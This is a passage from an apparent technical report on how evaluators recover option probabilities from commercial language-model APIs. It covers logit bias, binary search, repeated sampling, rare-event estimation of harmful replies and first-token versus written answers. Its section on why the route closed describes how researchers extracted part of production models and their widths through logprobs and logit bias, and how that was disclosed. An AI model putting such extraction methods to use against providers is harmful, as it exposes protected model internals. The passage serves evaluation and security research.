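As B grows, this approaches pᵢ / s, the option's share. In the running example, C gets 79.6% with a bias of 10 and 80% with a bias of 100. The four letters' combined probability of 1% no longer affects the result. The reference token would recover that total, but only if it fits on the list. A top-5 list has room for it beside four options but not beside five.

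Relative values are enough to rank the options within one request, but they can mislead when an evaluator combines several requests, as a study of theory of mind shows. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can follow what one character thinks another character believes. The test had seven stories with 20 true-or-false statements each, half about mental states and half about facts in the story. The models answered under four prompt variants.

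Google's scoring interface for LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM let the researchers submit candidate tokens and get a log-probability for each. For OpenAI's models, they submitted the candidates through the logit bias setting instead, testing GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct in December 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024. They could not test Gemini because its API returned no log-probabilities. On the questions about mental states, GPT-4's overall score did not differ significantly from human adults' score, and GPT-3.5 did no better than chance.

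Street and colleagues sent the candidates in two sets of four: "True", "False", "TRUE" and "FALSE", then "true", "false", "Yes" and "No". They summed the probabilities of the three spellings of "true" and compared the total with that for "false". Their formula uses logits, which would put both sets on the same scale. If they instead entered the values that OpenAI returned under a large bias, the two sets would have been on different scales.

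Rescaling each set separately could reverse the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose the original probabilities are 0.30 for "True", 0.60 for "False", 0.0009 for "true" and 0.0001 for "false", with nothing on the other candidates. "False" should win by 67% to 33%. But if each set is rescaled on its own, "true" gets 90% of the second set, and the combined result is 62% for "true". The researchers report that choosing the single most probable candidate gave almost identical answers, but the same error would affect that check. Using the reference token in fifth place on each list would put both sets on one scale.

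### Recovery without log-probabilities

*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes how to measure the same gaps without seeing any log-probabilities. At temperature 0, the API always returns the token with the highest logit after the bias is applied. The smallest bias that makes option i replace the usual first token therefore equals z_R − zᵢ, and an evaluator can find it by binary search.

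For C in the running example, the search starts with a range of 0 to 100. With a bias of 50 the model writes C, so the gap is smaller than 50. It also writes C with biases of 25, 12.5 and 6.25. With 3.125 it writes "I", so the gap is between 3.125 and 6.25, and the search continues from the middle of that range. Each request halves the range, so narrowing it from 100 to 0.01 takes log₂(100 / 0.01) = 13.3 halvings, or 14 requests. An error of 0.01 in a logit changes the probability by about 1%.

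Four options require 56 requests, plus one without bias to identify the usual first token. The gaps give the options' shares as before. They also set an upper limit on C's true probability. "I" cannot have a probability above 1, so C can have at most exp(−4.80), or 0.82%. Calculating C's true probability would require knowing the probability of "I".

Morris and colleagues wanted the full distribution to reconstruct hidden prompts. Their procedure starts with a tiny bias and doubles it until the token becomes the most likely, then begins the binary search, so it doesn't have to assume a maximum logit gap. OpenAI's limit of 100 on the bias is unlikely to matter in practice, because a token with a gap of 100 is about 10⁴³ times less likely than the most likely token. Carlini and colleagues found that for most models every token was within that range on the prompts they used.

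If the evaluator only wants the highest-ranked option, one request is enough. Adding 100 to the logits of all four answer letters at temperature 0 makes the model write the letter with the highest logit. At temperature 1, it would instead sample each letter in proportion to its probability.

Some APIs might return a log-probability for the written token but for no others. Carlini and colleagues show that this is also enough. Lowering an option's logit by 1 removes part of its probability, which makes every other token slightly more likely. The rise in the first token's log-probability then reveals how likely the option was:

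pᵢ = (exp(y_R − y_R′) − 1) / (exp(−1) − 1)

where y_R and y_R′ are the first token's logprobs before and after the change. In the running example, lowering C moves the logprob of "I" from −0.0305 to −0.0254. Lowering A moves it by only 0.00025, which an API that rounds to three decimal places could hide.

All of these methods work best for single-token answers. A logit bias applies at every position in the reply, so an evaluator cannot raise one token at the first position and a different one at the second. This makes it much harder to score the full text of each answer, which the evaluator may want to compare with the results for the option letters.

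### What recovery costs

Carlini and colleagues compared six methods by how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones. Each additional bit of precision halves the error.

| Method | Log-probabilities the API returns | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token, four others per request | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| No reference token, five per request | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
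| Lowering one token by 1 | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Simple binary search | None | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Search on many tokens at once | None | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| The same, with better-chosen biases | None | 18.0 | 3.7 |

The method without a reference token should in theory need fewer requests than the reference-token method, but it was unstable, so the researchers had to repeat requests with adjusted biases. The best method without log-probabilities comes fairly close to the reference-token method in precision but needs about 15 times as many requests.

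The figure of 3.7 requests doesn't apply to a test with four options, because it is an average over a large vocabulary and relies on biasing many tokens at once, up to 300 in OpenAI's API. The paper's counting argument gives a lower limit on the number of requests needed for four options. If a reply can be any of five tokens (the four letters and "I"), it carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits of information. Four gaps at 13.3 bits each add up to 53 bits, so even a perfect method would need about 23 requests if every gap in the range were equally likely, compared with 56 for the simple search.

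The next table applies these methods to the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. It includes the requests that identify the usual first token.

| What the API offers besides logit bias | Requests per question | Requests for the full set | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs that reflect the bias | 2 | 2,546 | The probabilities of all four options |
| The written token's logprob, reflecting the bias | 5 | 6,365 | The same, with less precision |
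| Temperature 0 and text only | 57 | 72,561 | The options' shares and their gaps to the first token |
| Temperature 0 and text only, with equal bias on all options | 1 | 1,273 | The highest-ranked option |

Each request needs only one token of output, so even the longest of these runs is feasible for a well-funded evaluator. Recovering the full distribution takes far more requests. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens requires 25,000 requests for a single position, using top-5 log-probabilities and the stable formula. They give 800,000 requests for binary search at a precision of one millionth. That figure matches a base-10 logarithm, but each request halves the range, so the logarithm should be base 2 and the correct number is closer to 2.7 million.

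### Why the route closed

The same requests that recover option probabilities can reveal parts of the model. Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities and logit bias to extract the entire final layer, which holds the weights that turn the model's internal state into logits, from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found each model's width, the number of values in that internal state, which is 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Width gives a clue to a model's size.

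They also recovered the exact width of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full final layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, and did not extract either. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, confirmed the widths, and asked the researchers not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate. They measured a width of 4,600 to 4,650 and guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose a power of two.

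According to *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), a blog post with the same title as the paper, the researchers had a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected companies in December. Google then limited the combined use of log-probabilities and logit bias in its API, and OpenAI did the same on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had not offered logit bias, so its API was not vulnerable.

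OpenAI changed which log-probabilities it returned for requests that used both settings, but did not block those requests. A customer in *Logit_bias does not work now* had been adding 100 to selected tokens so that only those tokens would appear on the list. After 3 March, the bias still affected what the model wrote but no longer changed the reported log-probabilities. *llm api probs*, an alternative derivation of the formulas for recovering probabilities, now opens with a notice that the methods no longer apply because OpenAI returns log-probabilities from before the bias is added.

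This is enough to make the reference-token method fail. In the running example, the top-5 list still contains "I", "Sorry", C, "Unfortunately" and D, however much an evaluator raises the logit bias on A and B.

A longer list became available at about the same time, which limited the loss to evaluators. Customers in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* date the change to about 4 March and note that the API could now return 20 tokens instead of five. In the running example, a list of 20 includes all four letters without any bias. The list still omits some or all of the letters in the firmest refusals, where they rank below 20th place.

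The change also left binary search intact, because the bias still affects what the model writes. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was relying on the method's inefficiency to protect its models. That inefficiency is a much bigger obstacle for someone who needs thousands of logits on each of thousands of prompts than for an evaluator who needs four per question. OpenAI's unbiased log-probabilities even help the evaluator, because they supply the probability of "I", which binary search alone cannot provide.

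Carlini and colleagues also considered using this difference in volume as a defence, by capping the number of biased requests for any one prompt. By their formula, a cap of about 820 requests would hide whether a model's width exceeds 4,096, while a binary search over four options needs only 56. But a provider would have to track all users' prompts and stop people from spreading requests over many accounts, which the researchers saw as a significant drawback. They also discussed removing logit bias altogether, which would end its legitimate uses too. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers need not close the route, because it lets customers detect unannounced changes to a model.

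### Logit bias in 2026

OpenAI still documents logit bias but does not say clearly which models support it. Its help page on the setting limits it to "supported Chat Completions models" without listing them, and warns that the effect depends on the model and the prompt. In *GPT-5 update Documentation Errors*, a customer complains that the API reference describes settings such as logit bias without saying which models do not support them.

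An evaluator also has to raise the logit bias for every variant of an option letter, with and without a leading space. According to the help page, token IDs depend on the model, so a program that reuses IDs from an older model could raise the wrong tokens.

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that logit bias remains available well beyond OpenAI, with major software packages for running models and hosted APIs documenting the setting. The paper's experiments used open-weight models, where the evaluator can read the logits directly, so they do not show how reliably commercial APIs apply a bias.

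One customer's tests suggest that logit bias may not work on some OpenAI models. In a January 2025 thread, *API parameter logit_bias is non-functional, not affecting output at all*, the customer described asking gpt-4o whether a carrot is a fruit, with a bias of 100 on "Yes" and −100 on "No". The model still answered "No". The customer reported the same failure with gpt-4o-mini, GPT-4 and two dated versions of gpt-4o. Another contributor said that a milder bias had worked the month before on Microsoft's hosted version of gpt-4o.

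The customer's other settings may explain the failure. The test set both temperature and top_p to 0.0001, and such a low top_p leaves only the most likely token. If the API applied that filter before the bias, "No" would be the only token left, and no bias could bring back "Yes". A code sample in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* fits this explanation, since according to its comments, logit bias works on gpt-5-chat-latest only when temperature is 0 or 1 and top_p is 1. The sample is weak evidence, because it concerns a different model and its author describes no test.

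The order of these steps could also matter on models whose top_p the evaluator cannot control. One contributor to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* suspects that OpenAI fixes top_p at 0.98 on some GPT-5 models, whatever value a customer requests. In the running example, "I" and "Sorry" together have 98.2% of the probability. If the API applied a 0.98 filter before the bias, it would remove all four letters. An evaluator running a binary search would then see a refusal at every step and might conclude that the options were extremely unlikely.

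Very low log-probabilities may also be imprecise. The customer in the January 2025 thread received values such as −22.125 and −25.5, which suggests that OpenAI rounds them to steps of an eighth or more. Values close to 0 in the same thread have many more decimal places. Rounding to the nearest eighth can change a probability by about 6%, rarely enough to change which option comes first.

Binary search needs both logit bias and temperature 0, so it can't be used on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol or the current Claude models. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4.1 and the later versions of GPT-4o support both settings. On any model that accepts a logit bias, an evaluator can check that the bias works by applying a value of 100 to an unrelated token, such as "banana". If the model doesn't write that token, its replies under other biases are not evidence of the options' probabilities.

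## Repeated sampling as a substitute

An evaluator who receives only text can still estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears. This works on any model that returns text, because it requires neither log-probabilities nor a logit bias. The estimate is subject to sampling error, so rare answers require a large number of samples to measure accurately.

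### Counting answers

If k of n replies give a certain answer, the estimate of its probability p is k / n. The count follows a binomial distribution, so the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p) / (np))

In the running example, C has a probability of 0.008. Estimating it with a relative standard error of 10% takes 0.992 / (0.008 × 0.01) = 12,400 samples, about 99 of which would be C. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, whereas a binary search with logit bias halves its error with each extra request.

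The less likely options need even more samples:

| Option | Probability | Samples for a relative error of 10% | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0080 | 12,400 | 373 |
| D | 0.0010 | 99,900 | 2,995 |
| B | 0.0006 | 166,567 | 4,992 |
| A | 0.0004 | 249,900 | 7,488 |

The last column is calculated from (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of missing an answer n times in a row. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the number of samples needed to catch a model reproducing a training text almost word for word.

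If an answer never appears in n samples, its probability is below about 3 / n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p. An evaluator who draws 100 replies in the running example has a 37% chance of seeing no option letter. The evaluator could then conclude that each option's probability is below about 3%, but could not rank the options. The bound does not hold for an option that the API's top_p filter removes before sampling.

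*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of whether exercises can be protected against AI cheating, counts answers in this way when an API returns no usable probabilities. It makes 30 calls per item and calculates an exact Clopper-Pearson confidence bound. If an answer never appears in 30 calls, the upper bound at 95% confidence is 9.5%, close to the 10% from the rule of three. That is precise enough for answers a model gives often, but 30 calls would reveal little about C.

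Finding the most likely option takes fewer samples than measuring its probability. About one reply in a hundred is an option letter, so 1,000 samples yield ten letters on average. C would make up more than half of a set of ten letters about 97% of the time.

Rough estimates can also be useful when an evaluator combines many of them. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested this on the open model OLMo-7B with 3 million passages from its training data. Estimates from one, four and 16 samples per passage had correlations of 0.71, 0.85 and 0.92 with the actual probabilities. These correlations were measured across all the passages, so individual estimates could still be inaccurate.

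Small samples tend to give estimates of zero for unlikely words. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) reduces this problem by giving a word partial credit when the model writes a similar one. This method doesn't help with the option letters in multiple-choice questions, because a reply of "B" is no evidence that the model nearly wrote "C".

### Restricting replies to the options

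Sampling takes far fewer replies if the API can restrict them to the answer options. An evaluator can do this with an answer schema, a format that permits only A, B, C or D, or by adding the same large logit bias to all four letters. C then appears in about 80% of replies. With 100 samples, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. Reaching a relative error of 10% takes 25 samples, compared with 12,400 without the restriction. The result is C's share among the options, not its probability without the restriction.

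Ten restricted replies have the same 97% chance of producing a majority for C as ten letters picked out of 1,000 ordinary replies. Telling options apart takes more samples when their shares are close. If two options had shares of 40% and 35%, it would take about 1,200 samples for the gap between them to reach two standard errors.

The counts can match the first-token shares only if the temperature is 1, because any other value changes the shares. At 0.7, for example, C would appear in 92% of restricted replies instead of 80%. Recent Claude models always run at temperature 1.

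The model must also have no way to refuse outside the schema. If an API let the model decline through a separate refusal field, and the model did so 99% of the time, a hundred requests would return about one letter and the saving would disappear. A filter that blocks the question before the model answers would leave no letters to count.

Hidden reasoning before the answer also breaks the match, because the answer letter then depends on that reasoning. This rules out GPT-6 Astra, which always reasons. GPT-6.1 Terra, a faster model in the same family, accepts a reasoning effort of "none", according to OpenAI's model guide.

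Using a schema can also distort the result in two ways. Many schemas put a label such as "answer:" before the letter, so the counts measure the model's preference after that label, as they do with prefill. The API may also apply top_p before the schema. In the running example, a top_p of 0.99 would then leave C as the only letter, so C would appear in every reply and an evaluator would overestimate the model's confidence.

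### Noise in a benchmark score

An evaluator usually wants a score for a whole set of questions, which needs far less precision on each one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of such a score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, since a different set might have been easier or harder. The other comes from randomness in the model's answers to a given question. With n questions and K samples of each, the variance of the average score is

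(Var(x) + E[σ²] / K) / n

where x is a question's expected score and σ² is the variance of a single answer to it. More samples per question shrink only the second term. Exact probabilities remove it entirely.

If a model answers half the questions on a 200-question test correctly with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3, its expected score is 60%. Var(x) is 0.09, because each question's probability is 0.3 away from the average, and E[σ²] is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15.

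| Method | Requests | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|
| One sample per question | 200 | 3.5 points |
| Two samples per question | 400 | 2.9 points |
| Ten samples per question | 2,000 | 2.3 points |
| Exact probabilities | 200 | 2.1 points |

Ten samples per question give most of the gain in precision that exact probabilities would. If more questions of the same kind are available, the requests are better used on those. One sample on each of 533 questions gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and one on each of 2,000 questions would reduce it to 1.1.

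If the evaluator cares only about these 200 questions, perhaps because they cover a specific list of hazards, the choice of questions adds no error. The standard error is then 2.7 points with one sample per question, 0.9 with ten, and zero with exact probabilities.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the randomness, because it can bias the score. If the 200 questions were true-or-false, a temperature of 0 would turn every 0.9 probability of a correct answer into 1 and every 0.3 into 0. The score would drop from 60% to 50%, and its standard error would be 3.5 points, no better than with one ordinary sample per question.

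Miller's score gives credit equal to the probability of the correct answer. The usual multiple-choice score, which MMLU and WMDP use, gives full credit if the correct option ranks first and none otherwise, which is also what happens at temperature 0. To get that score from samples, an evaluator has to identify the most common letter for each question, and near ties will cause errors.

Extra samples are particularly useful for comparing two models on the same questions, such as a safety-tuned model and its helpful-only variant. Differences in question difficulty then partly cancel out, but the randomness in each model's answers remains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both sources of noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer randomness was usually the larger one in such comparisons. For two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming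 problems, a single run without pairing the questions could detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing the questions and averaging over many answers lowered this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. These tests require written solutions, so the relative size of the two sources of noise may differ for multiple-choice questions.

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a way to check a classifier's probabilities across a dataset by asking only once per example whether the probability exceeds a threshold. Repeated sampling and binary search both need several queries per example to estimate each probability.

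### Answers that follow reasoning

Exact probabilities are much less useful when a model reasons before it answers, because each measured probability reflects only one of the chains of thought the model could have written. Miller therefore recommends using next-token probabilities only for tests without a chain of thought.

Suppose a model chooses C 60% of the time. About 60% of its chains of thought end in C, which then has a probability of 0.99. The rest end in another option, and C then has a probability of 0.01. An evaluator who reads C's log-probability after one chain will therefore get a probability of 0.99 or 0.01 rather than one close to 0.6.

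Averaging over many chains gives the right figure, but access to log-probabilities barely reduces the number of chains the evaluator needs. With 100 chains, the standard error is 4.9 points when counting the written answers and 4.8 when averaging the exact probabilities at the end of each chain.

Log-probabilities would help more if the chains left the model undecided. If C had a probability of 0.6 after every chain, a single reading would be enough. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this is uncommon, at least for models that handle both images and text. In a test on 200 visual mathematics problems, a model answered, reasoned further and answered again with its earlier text still in its context. After one such round, the log-probabilities of its answers rose almost to zero, meaning near-certainty. The study reports a weaker form of the same effect in ordinary single-round reasoning,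 even when the chain never explicitly states the answer.

Researchers who have the weights also use sampling for this reason. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue in *Thought Branches* (2025) that a single chain of thought is not enough to interpret a reasoning model. They ran an open-weight model on a set of MMLU questions, 100 times per question with a hint that favoured a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They then selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For rates near 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of those questions may have passed the threshold by chance.

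### Very rare answers

Firm refusals can make an answer far less likely than C in the running example. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably measuring an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples. That would yield about ten occurrences and a relative error of about 32%.

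Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a small sample can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-tuned open models, without jailbreak prompts. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the corresponding figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

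An automated judge labeled the replies as harmful or harmless, and the count of requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 is very sensitive to its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged an average of one in 10,000 harmless replies, a request that never produced a harmful reply would still have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 10,000 samples. The differences between models suggest that such errors don't fully explain the percentages, but the percentages are less certain than the sample size implies.

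Angell and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, importance sampling. It draws replies from a second model that produces the rare behaviour more often, then gives each reply x a weight that corrects for this:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, p is the probability of the reply under the tested model, and q is its probability under the second model. If the second model writes a reply 100 times as often as the tested model, each occurrence counts for one hundredth. The researchers made the second model by altering the tested model's activations. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

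Calculating the weights requires p(x), the tested model's probability for a supplied text, which an API that returns only text does not provide. The method is useful for behaviour that can be worded in many ways. It would be pointless for a single answer letter, because p("C") is already the quantity the evaluator wants to estimate.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a related problem in which the input varies at random and the model always writes its most likely token. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. To establish the true probabilities, they used 2³² samples (about 4.3 billion) per set of inputs for each of three small models. They allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the targets even once. Importance sampling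 gave the best estimates, ahead of methods that extrapolate from the model's internal values. Both approaches require access to the model's internals.

Later work estimates similarly low probabilities in larger models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event and uses that copy as the second model in importance sampling. The paper tests more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% were within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average.

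Liu and colleagues' method samples only from the original model. It pauses the replies partway through, groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event, and makes extra copies of those in the more promising groups. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the total weight of a group stays the same and the estimate remains unbiased however the groups are chosen. The researchers use the model's internal representations to sort the replies. An outsider could in principle sort by the text instead, but would still need an API that can continue a partly written reply. The method can't help with one-token answers, which can't be paused partway. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) works in the model's activation space, which commercial APIs do not expose.

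Forecasting is another way to reduce the number of samples needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows a certain behaviour. They take the ten highest values from a small set of prompts and extrapolate to the highest value in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest value among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

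Most of the team worked at Anthropic and could read log-probabilities for Claude models, which Anthropic's customers cannot. One pass through the model gave the probability of a specific harmful sentence. This took little compute, but it missed every other wording of the same information. To cover those, the researchers ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 prompts. They sampled 100 replies to each prompt, or 500 where the behaviour was very rare, for a total of at least a million replies. Customers could have run this experiment themselves. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

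### Probabilities that change between requests

Sampling has one advantage over a single log-probability reading because the probabilities behind an API vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that the log-probabilities GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" varied over two weeks.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced much of this variation to the way servers group requests into batches. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a change in batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. One customer's result can therefore depend on how many others are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that this is the main reason nearly all such services give varying results.

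*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on several kinds of hardware and found significant variation for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but very little near 0 or 1. The softmax function explains this pattern, because a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 50% moves by 2.5 percentage points and C's 0.8% moves by 0.08 points. That is still a tenth of C's probability, so an estimate of a rare answer can have a noticeable relative error.

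If the fluctuations are independent between requests, repeated sampling averages over them and the binomial formula still holds. But requests all sent within a few minutes may share the same conditions and be slightly off in the same direction. The formula would then understate the error, so it is safer to spread the requests over several days.

### What sampling costs

OpenAI's *Pricing* and an OpenAI help page both list GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The help page lists GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10. The table applies these prices to WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, assuming each request uses 200 input tokens and 10 output tokens, or 1,000 output tokens when the model reasons first.

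| Method | Model | Samples per question | Requests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, reasoning off | GPT-6 Sol | 1 | 1,273 | $0.64 |
| Sampling restricted to the options, reasoning off | GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 127,300 | $64 |
| Unrestricted sampling, reasoning off | GPT-6 Sol | 12,400 | 15.8 million | $7,900 |
| Sampling with reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 127,300 | $6,600 |

Log-probabilities are a hundred times cheaper than restricted sampling, but both cost so little that the difference would rarely matter to an evaluator. Only unrestricted sampling and reasoning are expensive. OpenAI charges half price for GPT-6 Astra requests that can wait for batch processing, which would reduce the last figure to $3,300. Taking ten samples per question instead of 100 would reduce it further to $330, and ten may be enough for an overall score. OpenAI's discount for repeated input would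 save little, because input accounts for only 4% of the cost.

Rate limits can be a bigger obstacle than price. At an assumed limit of 1,000 requests a minute, the restricted test would take about two hours and the unrestricted one 11 days.

Repeated sampling is expensive and slow when answers are very rare. If each correct option had a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the API did not allow restricting the output, estimating that probability with a relative error of 10% would take 10 million samples per question. The full set would require 12.7 billion requests, which would cost $6.4 million on GPT-6 Sol and take about 24 years at the same rate.

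## Tests of whether option probabilities match written answers

An option's probability is measured at a single position in the reply, while a written answer depends on everything the model writes. Researchers have compared them on models whose probabilities they can read in full and found that the two often don't match, for reasons that vary by model and question format.

### The first comparisons

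In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tested whether a model's probabilities reflect knowledge of language that is missing from its answers to questions about language. They used three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families.

| Task | Items | Direct measurement | Prompted version |
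|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple sentences, 222 news items | Probability of the real last word | "What word is most likely to come next?" |
| Pick the more plausible word | 395 pairs | Which word is more probable | The same question, with both words named |
| Judge a sentence | 735 pairs | Which sentence of the pair is more probable | Whether each sentence is good English, yes or no |
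| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | As above | Which sentence is better, 1 or 2 |

Direct measurement nearly always did best. Results from prompted questions correlated more weakly with direct measurements the further the questions were from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing prompted questions does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

However, the study's prompted answers also came from probabilities, by comparing "Yes" with "No" or "1" with "2", so it gives no rate of disagreement with written text and has no data on refusals. Scoring the letters A to D on a test such as WMDP is also a form of prompting, so the advantage of direct measurement may not carry over to it. Grammar also suits the direct method unusually well. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the two sentences being compared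 differ in only one feature. The options in a biology question differ in many ways.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared option probabilities with written answers. They gave six Llama-2 and Mistral models 414 survey questions on public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. They took the most probable option letter as the first-token answer and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the text. The classifier agreed with human labels 99% of the time.

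The two answers differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. The figure fell to 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained part of this, since the smallest Llama-2 refused about half the questions, but much of the disagreement had nothing to do with safety. On MMLU, where answers are right or wrong, the results were:

| Model | Questions where the two answers differ | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first-token answers |
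|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

The written answers were more accurate than the first-token answers for every model, whereas an evaluator looking for hidden knowledge would hope for the opposite. But the overall accuracies don't show how often only the first token was right. For Llama-2 7B, the two answers differ on 51.4% of questions, where at most one can be correct, and the written answers are 6.1 points more accurate overall. The first token could therefore have been the only correct answer on between 0% and about 23% of all questions.

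Llama-2 7B also refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written score there was zero. Wang and colleagues report that its first-token score was very much higher. Guessing alone would produce a gap of 25 points, so this case does not establish that the model knew the answers it refused to give.

The wording of the prompt also affected which letter was most probable. When the instructions included a sample question with "Answer: C", Llama-2 70B's most probable letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers were also more robust to changes in the prompt than first-token answers, except in a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers agreed, where both were about equally robust.

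### Answers that begin with other words

Newer instruction-tuned models can be even less likely to open with a letter. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, tested eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with and without a fixed opening that the researchers placed at the start of the answer. These are the MMLU results for four of them:

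| Model | A letter is the most likely first token | The same, after the fixed opening | Accuracy from letter probabilities | The same, after the fixed opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Llama-3.1-8B would rarely have started its answer with a letter, yet its most probable option letter was correct on 63.1% of questions. Option letters can evidently be informative even when the model is unlikely to write them first. Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, scored 33.9% from its letter probabilities, not far above guessing, but 70.2% when the prompt asked for a letter only and 72.1% with the fixed opening. An evaluator who used only the first format would have badly underestimated the model.

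Instruction tuning creates this problem by moving probability towards conversational openings. In the running example, the four letters hold 1% of the first-token probability, so their ranking describes how the model would answer if it began with a letter, which it almost never does. Sometimes "A" is not even an answer but the first word of a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C".

Tuning can also make the probabilities a poor guide to confidence. With the fixed opening, Llama-3.1-8B's calibration error on MMLU fell from 0.206 to 0.129. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so reported confidence depends on the prompt format as well as the model. On three other benchmarks, scores based on letter probabilities after the fixed opening often matched the accuracy of freely written answers. Current Claude models do not accept a customer-written opening, so outside evaluators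 cannot use this method on them.

Outsiders also cannot repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison on GPT-6.1 Sol, which always reasons and returns no log-probabilities. Researchers studying such models have instead tested whether the written choice stays the same after a change that should not matter, usually to the order of the options.

### Preferences for a letter or position

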